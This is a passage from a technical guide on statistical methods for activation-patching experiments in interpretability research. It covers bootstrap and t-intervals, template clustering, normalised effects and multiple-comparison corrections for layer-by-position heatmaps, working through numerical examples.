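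The number of resamples is easily confused with the sample size. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, patched small networks that classify handwritten digits, ran each evaluation 50 times on 500 data points, and calculated 95% intervals from the runs, which the paper calls bootstrapping. Such an interval must come from the spread among runs. Dividing that spread by the square root of the number of runs, here √50, would narrow the interval with every extra run without any new data.

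### Why it is too narrow with few prompts

The bootstrap standard error in the example is 0.227, slightly below the 0.239 from the formula, because the two methods use different divisors. The formula uses the usual standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 because deviations from a sample's own average tend to be smaller than deviations from the true mean. The bootstrap treats the ten effects as the entire population, so it divides by n. This makes the bootstrap standard error of a mean too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.95 for ten pairs and 0.89 for five.

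Unlike the t-interval, the percentile interval also isn't widened to account for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. Together, the two faults make it 0.88 logits wide in the example, compared with 1.08 for the t-interval. For bell-shaped effects, a nominal 95% percentile interval contains the true mean about 85% of the time with five pairs, 90% with ten and 94% with 30.

Hesterberg gives a simple correction, the expanded percentile interval, which cuts off less than 2.5% at each end. The share cut off at each end equals the share of a normal distribution more than √(n/(n − 1)) × t standard deviations below its mean. With ten pairs, that share is about 0.9%, and the interval becomes 0.64 to 1.71.

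### Skewed effects and the BCa interval

One effect in the example, 2.9, is almost twice as large as the next. Without it, the t-interval would be 0.56 to 1.24. The outlier raises the upper limit by 0.4 but leaves the lower limit unchanged, because it increases both the average and the standard error.

This link between average and standard error makes skewed data a problem for the t-interval. If a few prompts in the population have very large effects, a sample that happens to miss them has both an average that is too low and a standard error that is too small, so its interval stops short of the true mean. A sample with too many of them has an average that is too high, but its interval is usually wide enough to include the true mean anyway. The t-interval therefore falls entirely below the true mean much more often than entirely above it. To balance these errors, an interval has to extend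 further towards the long tail, which the percentile interval does slightly. The 2.9 is absent from 35% of resamples and appears at least twice in 26%, which gives the resampled averages a longer tail on the right.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which Efron introduced in 1987, goes further. It uses the same resampled averages but changes where to cut them, with two numbers estimated from the data. The bias correction z₀ measures how far the resamples are off-centre: about 53% of them fall below 1.10 instead of half, which gives z₀ ≈ 0.07. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes with the mean. For a simple average it is the skewness of the effects divided by 6√n, here 1.28/19.0 ≈ 0.07. Each cut-off is then at the level

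Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) ),

where z is −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper, and Φ converts a normal score to a percentage. If z₀ and a are both zero, this gives back 2.5% and 97.5%. In the example it gives 5.4% and 99.2%, so the interval shifts to the right, to about 0.76 to 1.72.

| Method | 95% interval for the mean effect |
|---|---|
| 1.96 standard errors | 0.63 to 1.57 |
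| t-interval | 0.56 to 1.64 |
| Bootstrap, percentile | 0.71 to 1.59 |
| Bootstrap, expanded percentile | 0.64 to 1.71 |
| Bootstrap, BCa | 0.76 to 1.72 |
| t-interval adjusted for skewness | 0.74 to 1.82 |

The last row uses a formula from Hesterberg, which moves both ends of the t-interval by κ(1 + 2t²) standard errors, where κ is the skewness divided by 6√n.

BCa corrects for skewness but not for small samples. Its interval is 0.96 wide, still narrower than the t-interval. It also needs more resamples, since the upper limit here depends on the top 0.8% of them, only eight values out of 1,000. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used BCa with 1,000 resamples for a correlation coefficient that summarises how well a model detects medical hazards. BCa is a sensible choice for that statistic because it is not an average, though 10,000 resamples would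 have taken almost no extra computing time.

Ten prompts are too few to show which row of the table is best. That depends on how common prompts like the one at 2.9 are in the population, and one observation is little evidence of that. All six intervals exclude zero, so the choice doesn't affect the claim that the head matters, but it would affect a claim that the mean effect is below 1.7. Adding prompts helps more than refining the formula. With 100 equally skewed effects, the skewness adjustment would move the interval by 0.014 logits, compared with 0.18 for ten.

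### Are normal intervals safe below a few hundred prompts?

Researchers who evaluate language models disagree on the same question. Miller recommends intervals that extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. These are based on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent values with finite variance approximately follows a bell curve, even if the single values don't. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, reply that many benchmarks now have only tens or hundreds of questions, and that intervals based on the theorem are too narrow for them.

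Their main evidence is a simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets of right and wrong answers at each of four sample sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), then counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The percentile bootstrap also fell short. The Wilson interval, an old formula for proportions, did well even with few questions, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all accuracies are equally likely.

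Much of this comes from the scores being either 0 or 1. If a model answers all ten questions correctly, its scores have a standard deviation of zero, so the normal interval has no width. Logit differences are rarely all identical. If the effects are normally distributed, a multiplier of 1.96 gives almost 95% coverage with 100 pairs, and the t-interval is exact at any sample size. A Bayesian analysis of such effects with the standard uninformative prior gives the same t-interval. The Wilson formula doesn't apply to continuous effects.

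However, three of the objections do apply here. The first concerns components that act on few prompts, such as a head that responds only to one rare name. Its effects are almost yes-or-no scores. If the name appears in 1% of prompts, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it. Every measured effect is then zero, so both the t-interval and the bootstrap give an interval of zero width at zero, even though the true mean effect is not zero. Milder skewness causes smaller errors, but Hesterberg still rejects the textbook rule that 30 observations are enough and suggests thinking of 5,000 instead.

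Some patching results are also counts, such as the share of prompts on which a patch changes the model's answer. Basu and colleagues took 79 medical hazards that a model had missed and tried to correct the misses by pushing the model's activations at one layer towards those typical of detected hazards. This intervention, which they call activation patching, corrected 6 of the 79, or 7.6%, with a Wilson interval of 3.5% to 15.6%. Another intervention, on features learned by a separate network, corrected none. For that result, the normal formula would give an interval of zero width at 0%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 4.6%.

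Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow for statistics other than averages. Bowyer and colleagues found this at small sample sizes when they simulated the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error in one ratio. A normalised patching effect is also a ratio, so its bootstrap interval from 20 prompts may also be too narrow. They don't give a sample size above which normal intervals are safe, because it depends on the data. For patching, a plot of the individual effects is a better guide than a fixed sample size. If a few prompts account for most of the average, the interval is unreliable even with hundreds of pairs.

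### Redrawing whole pairs and comparing two components

Resampling should draw whole prompt pairs, keeping all the measurements from each pair together. Resampling the unpatched and patched logit differences separately would be a mistake, because the variation that the two runs share would no longer cancel. If each run's logit differences had a standard deviation of 1.5, separate resampling would give a standard error of about 0.67 for the example head instead of 0.23.

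The same applies to comparisons between components. Suppose a second head, patched on the same ten prompts, has these effects:

1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 0.1, 2.2, 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 1.3, 0.3

Its average is 0.90, with a t-interval of 0.48 to 1.32. This overlaps most of the first head's interval, 0.56 to 1.64, and many readers would conclude that the data can't separate the two. The differences on each prompt tell another story:

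0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.7, −0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0

The paired differences average 0.20 with a standard deviation of only 0.26, and the t-interval for their mean is 0.01 to 0.39. This is weak evidence that the first head has the larger mean effect. Treating the two lists as unrelated samples would give an interval of −0.44 to 0.84.

Pairing helps this much because the two heads' effects have a correlation of 0.95. Two separate intervals don't show this correlation, so a reader can't calculate the paired result from them. Miller therefore asks authors to publish the correlation along with the standard errors.

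When a bootstrap resamples a prompt, it includes that prompt's effects for both heads, which preserves the correlation between them. The same method works for a heatmap with hundreds of cells, although intervals that hold for all cells at once have to be wider than intervals for individual cells.

### Resampling whole templates

So far each of the ten prompts had its own template. Now suppose that there were only five templates with two prompts each, and that the effects group as follows:

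| Template | Effects | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5, 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.6, 1.4 | 1.0 |

The overall average is still 1.10. Hesterberg's general rule is to draw bootstrap samples the same way the original sample was drawn, so the right procedure depends on the claim.

If the claim covers only these five templates, each resample keeps all five and redraws prompts within each one. With two prompts per template, this makes the bootstrap standard error too small, because the factor √((n − 1)/n) applies to each template separately and equals 0.71. The bootstrap standard error would be 0.118, whereas the formula for fixed templates gives 0.167 and a t-interval of 0.67 to 1.53. Hesterberg encountered the same problem at a British government department, which had surveyed welfare fraud with two people in each group.

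If the claim is about wordings in general, the researcher resamples whole templates, keeping both prompts from each. Because every template has the same number of prompts, this is equivalent to treating the five template averages as the data. The t-interval from those averages is 0.25 to 1.95, wider than the 0.56 to 1.64 from treating all ten prompts as independent.

Resampling only five templates doesn't reproduce this width. There are just 126 different resamples, and the percentile interval is 0.58 to 1.72. The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for related questions, does no better. It adds the products of deviations within each group to the ordinary variance and comes to 0.28. Multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval of 0.54 to 1.66, almost the same as the interval that ignores the templates. The formula is meant for many groups, and with five it underestimates the variation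 between them.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly this goes wrong, using a language model's scores on school mathematics questions generated from templates. Each simulated evaluation used 100 questions from either many templates or a few. Qiu then checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool of questions.

| Templates × questions | Questions treated as independent | Whole templates resampled |
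|---|---|---|
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

Resampling templates is clearly better than ignoring them, but ten templates are too few. Qiu divided the ten among three difficulty levels, so ten templates of a single kind might do somewhat better. On a programming benchmark where the groups were software repositories, coverage was 53% with two repositories and 0% with one. Resampling a single group always returns the same data, so the interval has no width.

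Qiu mentions two corrections for small numbers of groups, an adjusted standard error called CR2 and a variant of the bootstrap called the wild cluster bootstrap, but notes that both still depend on the groups in the sample. Qiu instead estimates the within-template correlation from a pilot on other templates and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For 10 × 10 questions and a correlation of 0.74, the factor is 2.8, and coverage on the concentrated designs rose to between 93% and 98%. Qiu advises using at least 15 sources in the pilot. A patching researcher who has already measured similar heads on many templates could use the correlation from that work, though nobody has shown that it transfers from one head to another. With five or ten templates and no such data, the t-interval on template averages is the simplest defensible choice.

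### Normalised effects and small denominators

With a normalised effect, each prompt pair has two numbers, the amount that the patch restores and the total it could restore (the gap between the clean and corrupted runs), and there are two ways to average them. Take three pairs:

| Restored | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

The mean of the ratios is 5.0/3 = 1.67, which would mean that the patch restores more than the full effect. The ratio of the sums is 2.9/5.1 = 0.57. This is also an average of the three ratios, but it weights each one by its denominator, so the third pair gets a weight of 2% instead of 33%.

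The two estimates also differ in precision. The standard error is 1.17 for the mean of ratios and about 0.10 for the ratio of sums, R. The second figure is the standard deviation of the residuals, restored − R × total, divided by the product of √n and the average total. Three pairs are too few to trust either standard error, but the difference would remain in a larger sample if totals near zero kept occurring. If the total can be arbitrarily close to zero while the restored amount is not, the mean of ratios may not have a finite expected value. In that case it does not converge as prompts are added, and a confidence interval around it is meaningless.

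A bootstrap for the ratio of sums resamples whole pairs, sums the numerators and denominators separately, and divides once per resample. This works as long as the average total is many standard errors from zero. Dropping prompts with small totals also stabilizes the ratios, but it changes the population, so a paper that does this should state the cutoff.

This problem first drew attention in tests of whole circuits, whose faithfulness is a ratio of the same kind. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), which found the gap between the two averages for the indirect-object circuit, also reported scores as high as tens of thousands of percent on single prompts. It concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that a good circuit's scores should have low variance across prompts. If the variance is high, a respectable average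 might come from very high and very low scores that cancel out.

Wu and colleagues investigated the extreme scores and consider them largely benign. They measure unfaithfulness as |1 − circuit's effect / full model's effect|, where each effect is the change in output between the corrupted and the clean prompt. On a task where GPT-2 small must choose between singular and plural verbs, they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that averaging over other prompts couldn't cause a bad score. One prompt still reached an unfaithfulness of about 20 with a circuit of 826 edges. The same prompt scored 0.27 with only 31 edges and around 80 at another circuit size, although adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the model.

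Extreme scores mostly occurred on prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero. The difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, but dividing it by a very small effect produces a large score. If the model's effect is 0.005, a difference of 0.1 gives an unfaithfulness of 20. Wu and colleagues also found that when the model's effect is weak, the effects of the most important edges shrink more than those of the other edges, so the edges left out of a circuit of fixed size carry a larger share of the total.

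This is good evidence that the huge percentages come from small denominators. It doesn't fully resolve the concern about cancellation, because a circuit can overshoot on some prompts and undershoot on others even when every denominator is large. Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of sums for a whole dataset, partly because circuit discovery already adds up edge scores across prompts and partly because it gives less weight to prompts with weak effects. But it also lets positive and negative errors cancel, which hides the variation criticized in the 2024 paper. The average absolute difference between circuit and model, reported in logits with its own confidence interval, would show that variation without dividing by anything close to zero.

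## Testing every layer and position: correcting for multiple comparisons

If a component's true mean effect is zero, a test at the 5% level still comes out significant one time in 20. That risk is tolerable for a single head chosen in advance, but most patching experiments test a whole grid. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small at 12 layers and 15 token positions, averaging over 30 indirect-object prompt pairs. If none of the 180 cells in such a heatmap had any effect, testing each one at the 5% level would still produce nine significant cells on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant cell would be 99.99%.

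Cells in a real heatmap aren't independent. The residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next, so patching the same position at layer 5 or layer 6 tends to have similar effects on a given prompt. The average number of false positives is still nine, but they cluster in adjacent layers. A handful of unusual prompts can therefore produce five significant layers in a row at one position, which looks like a finding.

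Larger searches have more room for false positives:

| What the sweep tests | Number of tests | Expected false positives at 0.05 if nothing has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 7 |
| Residual stream, 12 layers × 15 positions | 180 | 9 |
| Pairs of GPT-2 small heads in different layers | 9,504 | 475 |
| Edges in GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 1,625 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features at one layer of Pythia-70M | 32,768 | 1,638 |

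A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can patch these features one by one, as they do with attention heads. Tests of head pairs measure how much one head influences another in a later layer. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) runs these tests only on heads already identified as important, which limits the number of tests. With 26 heads, there are at most 325 pairs to test.

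### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

A correction can limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set of tests. Or it can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Suppose the 180 cells give these eight smallest p-values (invented), and that the other 172 are too large to pass any correction:

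| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000278 | 0.000278 | 0.000278 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.000278 | 0.000279 | 0.000556 |
| 3 | 0.00028 | 0.000278 | 0.000281 | 0.000833 |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.000278 | 0.000282 | 0.00111 |
| 5 | 0.0015 | 0.000278 | 0.000284 | 0.00139 |
| 6 | 0.0016 | 0.000278 | 0.000286 | 0.00167 |
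| 7 | 0.0040 | 0.000278 | 0.000287 | 0.00194 |
| 8 | 0.0090 | 0.000278 | 0.000289 | 0.00222 |

**Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each cell needs a p-value of at most 0.05/180 = 0.00028. The chance of one or more false positives is then at most 0.05, however the cells are related, because it can't exceed the sum of the 180 individual chances. Two cells meet this threshold. Detecting a given effect at this threshold takes about 2.6 times as many prompts as in a single test at 0.05.

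**Holm** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/180, the next with 0.05/179, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The thresholds rise because if the smallest p-value belongs to a real effect, only 179 cells remain where a false positive could occur. Three cells pass. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni, needs no extra assumption and never finds fewer cells, so simplicity is the only reason to prefer Bonferroni. The gain is small when only a few cells out of many have an effect. If 90 of the 180 cells had already passed, the next threshold would be twice the first.

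**Benjamini-Hochberg** limits the false discovery rate. It sets each cell's threshold at 0.05/180 times its rank, finds the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and counts that cell and all those above it in the table as significant. Here that rank is 6, so six cells pass, including the one at rank 5, which misses its own threshold. If every cell with a p-value up to 0.0016 counts as a discovery, cells without an effect contribute at most 180 × 0.0016 = 0.29 false positives on average, which is 4.8% of the six discoveries and so within the 5% limit.

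Six significant cells under Benjamini-Hochberg therefore support a weaker claim than three under Holm. Researchers can usually accept that one in 20 is false when they are listing candidates for further experiments, but they need family-wise control to name one particular cell as the place where the model identifies the giver.

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee also holds only under certain conditions on how the tests are related. It is proven for tests that are independent or positively dependent in a technical sense (roughly, one small p-value makes others more likely to be small). Neighbouring cells usually correlate positively, but two-sided tests on cells with effects of both signs don't always meet the condition. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/180, which is about 5.8. In the example, two cells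 would remain significant, one fewer than with Holm. The ordinary version usually keeps the false discovery rate close to its target in simulations, so most researchers use it and assume the condition holds.

When p-values come from too few random draws, a correction can make significance unattainable. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared sets of attention heads with 20 random sets each, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. Holm correction over the paper's 12 settings requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0042, so no result could pass, as the paper points out. Passing would have required at least 239 random sets. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used 500 random baselines for eight primary tests, and all eight remained significant after Holm correction, with corrected p-values of at most 0.02. A heatmap of 180 cells with a Bonferroni threshold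 requires at least 3,599 draws.

### The max-statistic sign-flip test

Bonferroni is wasteful when cells move together, because 180 correlated cells offer fewer chances for a false positive than 180 independent ones. Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem with thousands of neighbouring locations in a scan. Their solution, which *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes for images, carries over to patching:

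1. Compute a t-statistic for every cell, which is its average effect divided by its standard error.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt pair. On heads, reverse the sign of that pair's whole map, all 180 effects at once.
3. Recompute the 180 t-statistics and write down the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times.
5. Take the 95th percentile of the 10,000 maxima as the threshold. Every cell whose original t-statistic exceeds it in absolute value is significant.

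If patching has no effect on average and positive and negative effects are equally likely, a map with reversed signs is as plausible as the original. The 10,000 maxima therefore show how large the largest t-statistic gets by chance. A false positive occurs only if the largest t-statistic among the zero-effect cells exceeds the threshold, which happens in about 5% of experiments. This also holds when other cells have real effects, because the maximum over all 180 cells is at least as large as the maximum over those with zero effect. The test therefore supports claims about individual cells.

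Reversing whole maps preserves the correlations between cells, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains for brain images, so the threshold adapts to them. With many prompts and 180 unrelated cells, the threshold would be about 3.6 standard errors, nearly the same as Bonferroni. If the cells formed 20 groups, with perfect correlation within each group, the threshold would be about 3.0, and detecting an effect of a given size would take about a quarter fewer prompts.

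The symmetry assumption matters most for small samples. Suppose patching a head changes the logit difference by +0.9 on 10% of prompts and by −0.1 on the rest, so that the mean effect is zero. A sample of 20 prompts has a 12% chance of including none from the 10% group. All 20 effects are then negative, and the test gives a significant result for the head. An ordinary t-test has the same problem. With 100 prompts, the chance of including none from that group is 0.003%.

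The bootstrap doesn't assume symmetry, so it is an alternative for skewed effects. Each resample draws whole maps with replacement and records the largest distance, in standard errors, between any cell's resampled average and its observed average. If c is the 95th percentile of these largest distances, the intervals "average ± c standard errors" contain all 180 true means at once in about 95% of experiments. If the cells are unrelated, these intervals are almost twice as wide as separate 95% intervals. They also need a reasonable number of prompts, because the bootstrap can be unreliable with small samples.

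When the claim is about wordings in general, prompts that share a template should change sign together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, flips the signs of tasks by family, and its 14 families give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sign patterns. In one comparison, 24 of these patterns produced a difference at least as large as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.0015. Five templates allow only 32 patterns, and the original and its mirror image always count as extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. No cell can then be significant at the 0.05 level, however many prompts each template has. A single test needs at least six templates, and a cell in a 180-cell heatmap needs at least 13 to get below the Bonferroni threshold.

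### Clusters of neighbouring cells

Cluster-based tests treat a group of adjacent significant cells as a single finding. *Sustained posterior negativity (SPN) elicited by brief (20 ms) symmetrical stimuli*, a study of electrical brain activity, tests every combination of electrode and time point at an uncorrected 0.05 threshold, joins neighbouring significant points into clusters and sums the test statistics in each cluster. It then randomly swaps the condition labels 5,000 times, records the largest cluster sum each time, and compares the observed sums with those maxima. In a sign-flip version for a patching heatmap, the clusters would be runs of adjacent layers at the same position.

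A weak effect across six layers can be significant in a cluster-based test even if no single layer would be on its own. But the null hypothesis is that no cell in the map has an effect, so rejecting it shows that at least one does, without showing which. The edges of the cluster come from the uncorrected first threshold, which does not control false positives for single cells. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* therefore advises against reporting a significant cluster in a particular area and time range, since the test only supports the conclusion that the two conditions differ.

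For patching, this leaves out most of what the researcher wanted to know. If layers 7 to 11 form a significant cluster at the last position, the result might come entirely from layers 9 and 10, so the test would not justify saying that layer 7 matters. The outcome also depends on the first threshold, and *SHAP value-based ERP analysis (SHERPA)* finds no suitable guidelines for choosing it. When the statistic is the number of points in a cluster, *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* notes that the test is insensitive to effects that are short but strong. In patching, this would include a strong effect confined to one or two layers.

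Cluster tests also require a choice of which cells count as neighbours, and this is difficult. Adjacent layers share a residual stream, but adjacent tokens, such as "John" and "gave", can have unrelated roles. Cluster tests make sense for testing whether a position matters anywhere in the network. The max-statistic test is better when the researcher wants to pick cells from a heatmap.

### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

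Sparse-autoencoder features have no natural neighbours, and there are tens of thousands of them. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used model-X knockoffs to control the false discovery rate among them. The experiment used 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative to look for features related to sentiment in layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Of the 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation.

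A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do, but they carry no extra information about the labels. Enkhbayar trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 originals and copies, and scored each feature by the absolute weight of the original minus that of its copy. A feature unrelated to the labels is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of features at or below −t therefore estimates how many false positives lie at or above t. The method picks the smallest t at which

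(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features (25%) passed. Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 are false positives, but the 10% limit is guaranteed only for the average over repeated experiments, and the share in a single experiment can be higher. This guarantee also requires knockoffs that match the true distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but one of the ten highest-scoring features was zero on 95% of the inputs, which is far from normal. The paper's conclusion that the remaining 75% of features are noise also goes too far, because a feature with a weak signal can fail to pass.

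The method tests association with the labels, which Enkhbayar says does not necessarily imply causal importance. A feature can track sentiment without influencing the model's output. Patching each of the 512 features and applying Benjamini-Hochberg to the effects would test causal importance directly.

### Cells that cannot have an effect

In models with causal attention, such as GPT-2, positions before the first token that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts don't belong in the set of tests. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activations before that token are identical in the two runs. Patching there replaces a value with itself, and the effect is exactly zero.

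The Mary and John prompt has 14 tokens, or 15 with the start-of-text marker that patching software often adds. If only the second "John" is changed, the ten positions before it account for 120 of the 180 cells. Removing them leaves 60 and raises the Bonferroni threshold from 0.00028 to 0.00083. If the sweep patches the residual stream as it enters each layer, four more cells can be removed. At the first layer, the stream contains only token and position embeddings, which are the same in both prompts for "gave", "a", "drink" and "to". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also notes that patching at the first layer has practically no effect where the embeddings agree. If the corruption changed the first "Mary" instead, only the marker and "When" would come before it, and most of the grid would remain.

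The researcher should use the prompts and the architecture to identify structural zeros, and remove those cells before looking at the results. Dropping cells because their effects were small would make the correction too lenient. Leaving structural zeros in can also cause errors, because their t-statistics are zero divided by zero. If hardware rounding adds a consistent difference of a millionth of a logit, the t-statistic can be large.

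### Testing against a smallest effect that matters

Most of the other cells have some effect, however small. Changing a name slightly alters nearly every later activation, and there is no reason for the effects to average exactly zero. With enough prompts, almost every cell will therefore be significant, with or without a correction.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 indirect-object pairs and published 95% intervals for the 26 heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. When they copied corrupted activations into the clean run, all 26 intervals excluded zero. The effects ranged in absolute size from 0.024 ± 0.008 to 1.249 logits. A Bonferroni correction for 144 heads makes the intervals 1.83 times as wide, but all 26 still exclude zero. With the same spread across prompts, detecting an effect a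 tenth as large as the smallest one would take about 56,000 prompts.

When clean activations are copied into the corrupted run instead, the confidence intervals for four of the 26 heads clearly include zero. These heads help detect a repeated name, and the corrupted prompts did not contain one. So a mean effect of practically zero can occur, but here it results from the choice of corruption.

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, measured how much more attention each head pays to a passage when the task depends on it. The effect was still significant for 94 of 96 heads after Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and Mazaheri called the correction uninformative. When nearly every head is significant, the problem is the choice of null hypothesis.

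The remedy is to test against the smallest effect that matters, δ. The null hypothesis becomes that the mean effect lies between −δ and δ, and a cell passes only if its corrected interval lies entirely outside that range. If δ is 0.1 logits, about 3% of the model's average logit difference on this task, 19 of the 26 heads pass with the wider Bonferroni intervals. More prompts would not make a head with a true effect of 0.05 pass, since its interval would narrow around 0.05. Five of the seven heads that fail are backup heads, which can matter more once other heads stop working, so failing this test doesn't prove that a head is unimportant.

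This test needs more data than a test against zero because the distance to detect shrinks from |μ| to |μ| − δ. With δ = 0.1 logits, an effect of 0.3 logits takes (0.3/0.2)² = 2.25 times as many prompts. The researcher must also choose δ before seeing the results and defend the choice. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a study of bias in language models, tested whether swapping names and similar details changed more than 5% of a model's decisions, because errors in reading the answers could explain a rate up to that level. It then applied Benjamini-Hochberg to all 330 tests. Patching has no conventional value for δ, but a fixed share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs would be a reasonable choice.

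Testing against zero and then discarding small estimates is a common shortcut, but it gives a weaker guarantee because it doesn't show that the remaining effects exceed the cutoff. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, tracked how strongly each head of a video model concentrates its attention on a few frames. In four training runs with 448 or 588 heads each, Benjamini-Hochberg alone kept between 226 and 496 heads. Also requiring an increase of more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, left between 16 and 75. A head whose true increase is exactly 0.1 would pass this cutoff about half the time. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed gave 75 and 26 heads, and Ha and colleagues attribute the gap to the many heads near the cutoff.

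Another way to avoid testing against a null hypothesis of zero effect is to compare the selected heads with random ones. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) removed selected heads from a model with 144 heads and compared the damage on a copying task with the damage from removing random sets of heads. The selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability), against 0.029 for the random sets, and none of the 1,000 random sets had as large an effect. To test whether the heads were specific to copying, the paper then subtracted their effect on an arithmetic task. The difference was 0.139, which is within the range of the middle 90% of random sets (−0.130 to 0.163). The selected heads clearly affect copying more than random heads do, but whether they are specific to copying remains open. Because this comparison tests the selected heads as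 a group, it needs no correction for 144 tests, but it also supports no claim about any single head.

### Showing the cells that fail

A heatmap that leaves all non-significant cells blank suggests that their effects are zero. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) criticize the same practice in brain imaging and consider an exactly zero response unlikely anywhere in the brain's grey matter. In one of their examples, the usual strict threshold shows a single active region on the right side of the brain, but displaying the weaker results too shows similar activity on the left. A reader of the first image would have concluded that the response was one-sided, although no test had compared the two sides.

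They recommend showing all results, outlining the significant regions and using fainter colours for weaker results, and adding the estimated effects where possible. In a patching heatmap, colour can show the average effect in logits and outlines can mark the significant cells. Intervals for 180 cells won't fit in the plot, but they can go in a supplementary table. A reader can then distinguish a cell with an effect of 0.02 ± 0.01 from one with 0.4 ± 0.5. Both might fail the test, the first because its effect is small and the second because there is too little data.

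### Patching papers that correct their sweeps

Mazaheri's paper is the clearest recent example of correction in a patching study. Mazaheri copies activations from one prompt into another in the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B and measures how readable the donor prompt's answer becomes in later activations. Each sweep covers 12 to 42 cells and gets its own Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the false discovery rate within that sweep. If a family-wise method were instead applied separately to each of five sweeps at 5%, the chance of at least one false positive across them could be as high as 25%.

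Mazaheri ran the sweep of 42 components four times on 140 prompts about tracking objects, changing only which prompts supplied the activations. The runs had 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, but only 14 were significant in all four. Those 14 include the residual stream and the attention output at layer 39, the attention output at layer 48, and a head chosen in advance. The MLP at layer 39 had a significant negative effect in every run. Of the 12 components significant in some runs but not others, ten were single heads with very small effects.

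That instability can occur even when the correction works, because controlling false positives doesn't prevent missed effects. If the test has 50% power to detect a component's small real effect, that component will be significant in about half of all runs. A corrected list of heads from one set of pairings is therefore less reproducible than it looks, especially for heads near the threshold.

Other papers correct over different sets of tests. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) tested three interventions on six models and applied Benjamini-Hochberg to the 18 results. Fourteen remained significant, including all six from activation patching, whose largest corrected p-value was 0.023. This correction covers the final comparison across models, not a search over layers and positions. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) corrects its newer experiments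 within each family of tests, but reports that intervals and corrections are still incomplete for an older matrix of head experiments.

### Whether exploratory sweeps need a correction

Some researchers rely on effect sizes instead. Ha and colleagues base their conclusions on how large the change is and whether it repeats across training runs, partly because they suspect that their significance test rejects the null hypothesis too often. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets a minimum effect size in advance and treats permutation tests as supporting evidence where only a few rearrangements are possible.

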